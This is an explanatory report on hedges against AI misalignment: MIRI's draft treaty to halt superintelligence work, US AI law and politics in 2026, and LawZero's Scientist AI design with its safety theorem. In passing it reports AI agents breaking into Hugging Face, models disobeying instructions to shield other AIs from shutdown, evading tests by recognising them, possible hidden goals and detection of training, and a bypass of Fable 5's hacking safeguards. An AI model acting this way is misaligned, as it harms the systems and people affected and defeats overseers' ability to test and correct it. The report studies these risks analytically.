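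Some evidence suggests that there may be general laws about concepts for a theory to find. Wentworth and Lorell point out that small children learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already divide up the world in much the same way as the adults around them. Different neural networks also seem to form similar internal representations, and engineers can often merge parts of separately trained models. These observations are much weaker evidence for general laws about goals or trust, which a theory of alignment would also need.

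Even without such laws, theory can show that a plan would fail. Löb's theorem ruled out an obvious design for a self-improving AI before anyone built one, and Demski reports that tiling rules out most existing decision theories. Neither result required looking inside a network. But a theorem can rule out a plan only if the plan is stated precisely enough to check, and plans for aligning neural networks rarely are.

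## The case for slowing AI development by law and treaty

The hedges considered so far require researchers to solve a technical problem before AI becomes too capable. A slowdown would give them more time. MIRI, which gave up hope that alignment research would finish in time, has written a full draft of an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence. The US government has already forced one company to withdraw its best models, though only for 19 days.

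### How each instrument causes delay

Under a licensing law, a company needs the government's permission to operate or to offer a particular model. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would license AI companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), those worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority, and all would have to reapply every ten years. Licensing slows development if the conditions take time to meet, or if the government refuses or revokes a licence.

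A law requiring approval before release lets a developer train a model freely but not sell access to it until it passes a review. The delay is the length of the review plus the time needed to fix whatever the reviewers find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement has force only if the reviewing agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. A model can also cause harm before release, as when OpenAI agents running partly on an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face.

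A bigger problem with this instrument as a hedge is that reviewers would use much the same tests as developers. A model that behaves well only because it recognises tests would probably pass review, so the instrument does little to guard against hidden failure.

Governments could also order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to turn off their most powerful systems. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or stop a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside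 structured testing, so it might not have applied to that break-in.

A cap on training compute limits how much arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations, developers can use to train a model. Developers have made models more capable largely by training them with more compute, so a cap limits capability before a model exists and requires no testing. The limit is crude, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to write such a limit into international law.

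### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, goes into much more detail. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would have a veto over its decisions. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits, which start as follows:

| Training run | Rule |
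|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, many of which anyone can download, but could not improve them much.

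Inspectors would have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and submit a list of them. It would then have to update the list every 90 days and get permission to move chips.

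The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. At a realistic speed, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

Inspectors also have to check what the declared chips are doing. They could watch the chips in person or by camera, measure their power use, or rerun a sample of the work the operator reports. Another method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so slow connections would allow running models but not training them.

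New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. The coalition would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility.

The most controversial part of the agreement is a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think that a compute cap cannot last without them. On past trends, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 unmonitored H100s could complete in about a week. Progress can also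 be sudden. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

To check that nobody is breaking the research ban, governments would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work, and protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, so the task is large but not absurd.

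Countries that broke the rules would first face diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the agreement would allow other countries to sabotage a violator's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even if it had not signed. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

Most of these provisions have precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and a 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to such a measure, not that it will work for AI.

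The provision for inspecting suspected secret sites looks weak because every member of the executive council must consent to an inspection, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites, which the agreement expects both countries to keep using.

### Why a halt could work when other methods have failed

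Unlike training and testing, a halt does not depend on how neural networks generalise. If nobody trains an AI capable of taking over, it does not matter what goals that AI would have had, whether it would have recognised its tests, or whether anyone could have read its internal activity. A halt already in force would therefore protect against visible, hidden and late failures. It would also keep models below the level at which AI control stops working.

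People can accept this argument without being sure that alignment will fail. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. A halt would also reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the use of AI to build weapons, so people who are not worried about misalignment might support one.

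The draft agreement assumes that building a dangerous AI will continue to require thousands of specialised chips. Some other approach to AI might need far fewer, and the agreement would not be robust if that approach succeeded.

It also assumes that existing models are safe to keep using. This seemed reasonable in August 2025, because no model appeared able to contribute much to creating superintelligence, but it seemed much less reasonable by December 2026. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models write their own internal code and do more and more of their developers' work autonomously. If a halt started now, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was using permitted chips and existing models for banned research. Scher and colleagues expected this monitoring to be much harder than detecting a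 training run, and warned that it might become impossible if governments waited too long.

### What a delay is worth

A halt buys time but does not align anything, so its value depends on what researchers do with the time. Suppose the empirical methods have failed, dangerous AI is three years away, and technical research has a 5% chance each year of finding a method that works. The chance that it succeeds before the deadline is

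1 − 0.95³ = 14%

If a halt moves the deadline to eight years, the chance becomes

1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%

The five extra years are worth about 19 percentage points, but a funder can only pay for a better chance of getting them. If the money creates a 10% chance of such a delay, Δq in the value formula is 10% of 19 points, or about 2 points. With a 0.3 probability that the empirical methods fail, the money adds about 0.006 to the overall probability of success.

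The result depends on how fast research is progressing:

| Yearly chance of success | Success within 3 years | Success within 8 years | Gain from a 10% chance of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 0.5 points |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 1.9 points |
| 20% | 49% | 83% | 3.4 points |
| 50% | 88% | 99.6% | 1.2 points |

A slowdown is most valuable to people who think alignment is solvable but needs many more years of research, because extra time adds little if the research is nearly finished and nothing if it is hopeless. A slowdown also makes technical research more valuable, since a method that takes six years to develop is useful only if dangerous AI doesn't arrive first.

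The value of a halt also depends on its length. At 5% a year, a 10% chance of a 20-year halt is worth 5.5 points, and the same chance of a six-month pause only 0.2. This is one reason MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, though a longer halt is presumably harder to obtain.

The calculation also assumes that research continues at the same rate during the halt, which it might not. Alignment researchers would have no stronger models to study, and the research ban could cover some of their work. They would also lack the research help that supporters of AI control expect from more capable AI. If the yearly chance fell to 2% during the five extra years, the gain would drop from 1.9 points to 0.8. If governments funded alignment research heavily and the chance rose to 10%, the gain would be 3.5 points.

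Scher and colleagues doubt that developers should count on AI to do safety research. They argue that the first systems capable of helping may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't settle when to halt development. Halting before AI can do useful safety research is safer, though each year of the halt would probably produce less progress.

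The coalition would also need to know when to lift the halt. Suggested conditions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a scientific consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. If the consensus were wrong, the halt would only have postponed a hidden failure.

### American law and politics in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to get approval before it trains or releases an advanced model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers may show the government a new model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that both versions explicitly rule out mandatory licensing. The administration had still not published the framework in October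 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

Ten days after the order, the government took a much more forceful step when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from performing certain hacking tasks. Anthropic replied that other available models could perform the same tasks.

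The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first.

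So the government can cut off access to a frontier model within hours, without a new law. That matters in an emergency, but it is weak evidence that the government would impose a slowdown. The controls restricted access to two finished models and did not limit the training of new ones. Officials were also worried about misuse, not misalignment.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the idea and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The same month, the administration and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures. According to CNA's *US administration officials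 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year.

Congress has three serious proposals, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how far they go:

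| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before every advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

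The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to a real slowdown. It would let the regulator limit the growth of a company's model capabilities or the resources the company uses to develop them. The regulator could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so they would catch some dangers that testing only before release would miss.

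The political outlook for slowing AI development is better than it was a year ago. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the group Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development.

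A strict law is still unlikely to pass soon without substantial Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override a Trump veto. The SAFE AI Act draft has one Republican backer. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain.

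An international halt is much further away. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to one. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a joint declaration by the two heads of state, secure communication between officials, and advance notice of large training runs. These steps would build trust and some of the means of verification, but they would not delay AI development by themselves.

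### Secret projects and stockpiled chips

The most familiar objection to a slowdown is that other developers will keep going. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not make others join, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. An American law therefore gains little time unless it leads to an international agreement or American companies are much further ahead than this estimate suggests.

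Under a global agreement, the danger would be a secret project. Intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. At the speed used in the draft, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. In a year they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. That may not be enough to build superintelligence, but each improvement in algorithms would make a secret project of this size more dangerous.

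Experience with export controls also suggests that chips are hard to track. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that was a major Nvidia customer, allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China. The draft's monitoring would be much stricter than current monitoring, since inspectors would follow chips from the factory and could visit the buildings where they ended up. But inspectors would also have to account for chips sold before the monitoring began.

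Defenders of the agreement can reply that a secret project needs skilled people as well as chips. Any of those people might report the project, and they could not openly recruit or exchange ideas with outsiders, which would slow down even a government. The agreement would probably stop companies from training frontier models, but a patient government with a few thousand hidden chips would be much harder to stop.

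Another worry is that chips would accumulate during the halt. If the world's stock doubled every year for five years, developers would resume with 32 times as much computing power. Capabilities could then jump past the intermediate stages at which people might have noticed and fixed problems. A country could also break out of the agreement by using its declared chips to train a superintelligence before others could react.

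The draft lets the coalition limit how many chips factories make each year and bans research on more efficient chips. Destroying all AI chips and closing the factories would be safer, because a country might then need ten years or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

The agreement's rules for withdrawal are less convincing. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. A country that had decided to race for superintelligence would have little reason to hand over its chips before leaving. The agreement would then depend on the threat of sabotage or military attack, and carrying out that threat would be much more dangerous against China or the United States than against a weaker country.

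### Concentration of power

A government that can halt AI development can also misuse that power. Under the draft agreement, states would track researchers, gather chips into monitored buildings and decide which research is legal. Scher and colleagues accept that this creates some risk of authoritarian abuse but consider the alternative worse. They argue that if a company builds an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history.

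That reply is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon, but less so to those who think it is far off, because the state would gain its new powers immediately. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority, transparency, and control shared between countries as safeguards.

Events in the United States in 2026 show why those safeguards matter. The criteria for suspending Anthropic's models were never public, and the company negotiated an end to the suspension in private. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, a label it usually keeps for foreign adversaries, and the two sides were still in court over it. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the June executive order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking. An official with that much discretion could punish a company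 for its politics and claim safety as the reason. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to replace such improvised measures with a clear public process. The bills now before Congress could do this if they set out the criteria for blocking a model.

### Whether politicians will act without a disaster

Most of the political movement in 2026 followed visible events. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a remarkable change in the policy debate, especially within the Trump administration, to Anthropic's April announcement of a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Members of Congress introduced several bills within days of the Hugging Face break-in in July. A hidden failure would produce no such event, so a slowdown might resemble hedge A in the earlier example, which worked only after a visible failure.

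Politicians might slow AI down because of hacking, unemployment or the cost of electricity, and the delay would also protect people from a hidden failure that those politicians had not seen. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The government also acted against Fable 5 before any publicly known attack.

However, measures adopted for other reasons may not slow the right thing. A rule that makes data centres pay for their electricity might only raise the cost of training, and a misaligned model would pass a hacking test if it did not try to hack during the test. A cap on compute or on the growth of capabilities would help regardless of why it was adopted.

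Even a visible failure may leave too little time for new laws to take effect. The SAFE AI Act draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, around when programming would be fully automated under the fast forecast used at the AI control conference.

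## The case for AI systems that predict but do not pursue goals

If governments halted AI development, people would still have to decide what to build afterwards. One option is an AI that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own, and so none that could be misaligned. The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, from the Montreal non-profit LawZero. In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, training such a system is very unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

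### From tool AI to Scientist AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people worried about AI should think more about AI systems that work as tools. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky argued that much more powerful AI could work the same way.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that people would turn such tools into agents, because an agent that acts on its own is faster and cheaper than a tool that waits for a person to approve each step. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own experiments and data can learn more from the same resources. In 2019 Eric Drexler described an alternative in which advanced AI consists of many services, such as translation or engineering design, each with a limited task. Together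 they could do what a general agent does, but none would have long-term goals.

Developers have mostly done what Gwern expected. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal for Scientist AI, describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on general agents that plan and act by themselves. Its lead author was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who later founded LawZero.

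Bengio thinks the usual training methods give AI agents goals that nobody intended. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that a model in pretraining imitates text by people who were pursuing goals, so it also picks up behaviour that serves those goals. Reinforcement learning can add goals such as staying in operation and gaining control, because these help with almost any task. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio pointed out that some models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from being shut down. This behaviour seems unlikely to earn a model any reward, but people often protect others like themselves, so Bengio suspects the models learned it by imitating people.

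Scientist AI is meant to prevent unintended goals from forming, so that nobody has to find or contain them later. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, compares the system to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict where an apple will fall regardless of who is under the tree.

### Turning text into evidence

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the full design, which begins by rewriting the training data so that every record takes one of two forms. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs appear as plain facts. Everything else is recorded as something that someone said. For example, the false claim on the Flat Earth Society's website that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a true record once "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" is added in front of it.

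LawZero's predictor has to explain why someone made a claim, rather than predict the next words of a text. When a record reports that someone asserted X, the predictor is trained to assign a probability to "X is true" as one possible part of the explanation. For example, a flat-Earth society's claims are easier to explain by its members' shared beliefs than by a flat Earth, which would contradict many measurements.

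Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug has a 10% chance of working. A doctor who tests it will recommend it with probability 80% if it works and 20% if it does not. After one recommendation, the chance that it works is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

The chance rises to 64% if another doctor tests the drug independently and recommends it, but stays at 31% if that doctor is only repeating the first recommendation. Bengio accepts that today's language models may also form beliefs about what is true. But they answer questions as a person might, and those answers may differ from their beliefs. With Scientist AI, a user could put the question in the factual form and get the predictor's own estimate.

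Most questions about psychology or politics have no verified answers in the training data. Bengio says the proofs and program outputs are there mainly to teach the predictor the factual form, which it should then be able to apply to other subjects. If it cannot do this well, Bengio expects its answers to be uncertain rather than confident and false. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption that needs testing, for example by checking whether the predictor gives the same probability to a statement and its translation.

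### Training without a stake in the outcome

The predictor, Q, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an answer of 0.05. Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after starting from a broad set of possible explanations, favouring simple ones, and updating on all the data:

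Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is the context, P₀ is the starting belief and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. The training error is zero only if Q matches Pₙ on every question. No computer can calculate Pₙ exactly, so a real predictor would only approximate it. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. Q estimates the probability of each, and the system averages over several explanations.

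Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest, even if it is wrong, when it depends only on the data, the starting belief and the kinds of explanation considered, and not on the answer's possible effects.

The most important safety requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly. The player could predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. To remove this incentive, LawZero rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also bars developers from comparing versions of a predictor in use and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best. Companies might find this second rule hard to follow, because they would want to keep the version that worked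 best for their customers.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats publishing an answer as a hypothetical outside intervention and estimates what would follow. Developers can record what happened, but they can use the recorded outcomes only as data for a later training run.

The formal definition requires that swapping two possible futures that are equally likely under the starting belief makes no difference to training. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this symmetry with a number that moves up or down one step at a time, where a forecast of "up" makes an upward step more likely. A predictor with a hidden goal of reaching 5 would forecast "up" below 5 and "down" above it. The symmetry rules this out, because any pull towards 5 would require an equal pull towards −5.

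However, it could still pull the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues have not analysed. They also require only the training process to be symmetric, so an imperfect predictor can violate the symmetry by making lopsided errors.

### The guardrail

A separate program, called the scaffold, controls which answers the system releases. It queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the system gives the answer and the probability if it gives no answer. The scaffold withholds the answer if giving it would multiply the odds of harm by more than a set factor.

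In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, giving it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the scaffold would withhold the answer.

Designers can describe the harm in ordinary language. Bengio considers this a major advantage over provable safety, because nobody can write a mathematical formula for harm to people or society. If a description is ambiguous, the predictor should weight each reading by how likely it is to be the intended one. Suppose a description has two readings, and an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under the reading that is 70% likely to be intended and a 50% chance under the other. The combined chance of harm is about 15%, which is probably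 high enough to block the action.

The rule assumes that saying nothing is safe, which might not be true for a system that helps doctors in an emergency. Small risks could also accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raised the odds of harm by 1% and the effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold, though the scaffold might have approved every answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a separate assumption that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the predictor matched Pₙ exactly.

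### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training never reaches Pₙ exactly, so the safety argument has to cover imperfect predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit. They prove that, at every stage of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If a huge number of neural networks with random, untrained settings were sorted into groups whose members had about the same training error, R_shell would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a group.

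The share of dangerous predictors in each group is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the overall probability that the trained predictor is dangerous cannot be higher, whichever group it ends up in. The argument uses groups so that it compares the trained predictor with the very rare random networks that predict equally well. A typical random network is harmless, but it cannot predict anything, so its harmlessness is not evidence that a trained predictor is safe.

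R_shell should be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. For this harm to occur, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If it had an independent 1% chance of misjudging each turn, the probability of misjudging them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

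This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. Mistakes often have a shared cause, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programs. A predictor that failed to recognise emotional dependence as harmful might misjudge all 10,000 turns for that one reason. If one random network in a billion had this flaw, R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁹, however unlikely 10,000 independent mistakes might be.

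With R_shell at 10⁻⁹, the bound depends entirely on C_bad:

| Factor by which training enriches dangerous predictors (C_bad) | Upper limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000,000 or more | No useful limit |

A thousandfold enrichment would leave a risk of at most one in a million, far better than anyone can promise for today's models. An enrichment of 10⁸ would allow a risk of 10%. The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite but does not show which figure is closer to the truth. The claim that C_bad is small rests on a separate, informal argument that training contains no signal about the consequences of answers, and so could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

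Bengio and colleagues also give a more detailed bound for each group:

P(dangerous predictor in a group) ≤ exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

K is the logarithm of the enrichment from training. K₀ allows for the possibility that random starting networks are dangerous more often than expected. N is the number of ways to coordinate the mistakes. The last term, dΨ, measures how rare dangerous predictors are. The factor d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, which is enormous. Bengio and colleagues expect the other terms to depend mainly on the much smaller number of mistakes the harm requires. If they are right, even large enrichment makes little difference, because a factor of 10⁸ adds only about 18 to the exponent, while dΨ could be far larger.

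But Ψ could be close to zero if the harmful mistakes had little effect on the training error. Many predictors could then share those mistakes and still score well. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and have not yet shown, for any specific harm, that dangerous predictors are as rare as they expect.

Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar training errors. If they found several, that would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. A search that found none would be weak evidence for the claim unless it were very large. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a million, a developer would need to train about three million predictors independently and find none dangerous, using a test that detects every dangerous predictor.

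People who reject the enrichment assumption can still accept a weaker result. With unlimited computing power, the predictor would approach Pₙ, and the system would be safe if the guardrail worked properly with Pₙ. This result does not show how dangerous a predictor might be before it got close to Pₙ.

### What the theorem does not cover

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, and not an absolute guarantee. It concerns only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues list several things that it does not establish:

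- People could misuse an honest predictor to cause harm.
- The predictor could make honest mistakes because it lacked data or computing power. The theorem also measures harm by what Pₙ would expect, so it would miss a danger that the data gave no reason to suspect.
- An agent built on top of the predictor could be unsafe, and so could several predictors interacting.
- The network could contain knowledge that it does not express in its answers.

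The last of these is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. LawZero's partial solution is to express the predictor's hypotheses in ordinary language so that people can ask about them. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. That would be a large improvement on current models, but it might not expose a hidden failure if the relevant knowledge was in a part of the network that nobody could query in words.

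Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has deliberately selected the data to make the predictor cause harm. They specify what rewriting the data must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero has not yet published a test of a working Scientist AI. Its research list in November 2026 contained theory, overviews and one experiment, which used existing language models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

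Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. In one, it would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same material. In the other, it would continue training a larger existing model with the new data format and objective. The second approach would be much cheaper, but the mathematical argument would no longer apply, because the existing model would already have learned to imitate people.

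If the method works, measures of deception should improve steadily with more of the new training, without much loss of ability. LawZero has already had trouble measuring loss of ability. When it trained openly available models a little further, their benchmark scores usually fell, whatever the training data. Bengio suspects that the models' developers had tuned them to the benchmarks, so a lower score would not necessarily mean that Scientist AI training had made a model less capable.

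These experiments could show whether the method makes models more honest with acceptable tradeoffs. They would provide much weaker evidence about C_bad in a superhuman predictor, which may contain kinds of internal planning that a small model lacks.

### Could a predictor develop goals anyway?

Researchers have long worried that training a network for one purpose could produce an internal optimiser with a different purpose. A predictor might learn to plan because planning helps it predict people who plan. If some of that planning began to steer the predictor's own answers, it could be accurate in training and still have a hidden goal.

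Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous optimiser would have to either appear in the Explainer's written reasoning, where people could find it, or produce a coordinated pattern of wrong safety judgements. Such a pattern should be rare, they argue, because it would increase the training error. They also require training to include a substantial share of safety questions, so that these mistakes are penalised.

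This reply is reasonable for an optimiser that makes many mistakes during training, but weaker for one that answers almost every training question correctly and misleads people only in unusual situations. Suppose that 1% of the training questions concern safety and the optimiser gives bad answers to one in a million of those. Its mistakes would affect one training question in 100 million and barely change the average error. The reply then depends on training not favouring such optimisers for some other reason, which is the enrichment assumption again. If the networks that are easiest to train into good predictors also tend to be planners, C_bad could be large even though training never rewarded networks for the consequences of their answers.

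In the one experiment LawZero lists, researchers altered the internal activity of models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence had been altered. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. When given examples, they could also learn to tell two kinds of alteration apart. Developers have used one of these, dropout, during training, while the other, random noise, sometimes occurs when a finished model is in use. The researchers therefore raise the possibility that a model could detect when it is being trained. A hidden optimiser would need some such signal to behave differently after training. The experiment did not show that any model had a hidden goal.

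Another problem is that some predictions affect what they predict. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning if a trusted AI publishes a forecast above 70%, and a 40% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 90% and 40% would both be accurate, but the expected squared error is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second. A forecaster whose reward depended on real results would therefore have a reason to publish 90% and help the candidate win.

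Bengio thinks that earlier proposals for AI oracles, which would only answer questions, failed because their designers expected to train them on the accuracy of future predictions. An oracle with that objective could gain by lying to obtain more computing power, or even by killing everyone, since an empty world is easier to predict. Scientist AI's training uses only records of the past, so neither forecast in the election example would earn a higher reward. The scaffold looks for a probability q that remains accurate after publication:

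q = Q(y | x, the system publishes q)

If several values qualify, the predictor chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm. It can also publish nothing. This addresses the objection that the predictor would secretly choose the outcome. But a powerful system's forecasts could still influence an election, and whoever wrote the rule would have some control over how.

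A similar objection is that people could use an honest predictor to build something dangerous. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the earlier proposal, argues that the proposal does not fully consider the consequences of success. Someone could design an agent with help from a predictor that understood AI research better than any person, asking it one question at a time. The guardrail might block the answers, but Bengio acknowledges that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. A safe predictor would therefore still need secure storage and laws about its use.

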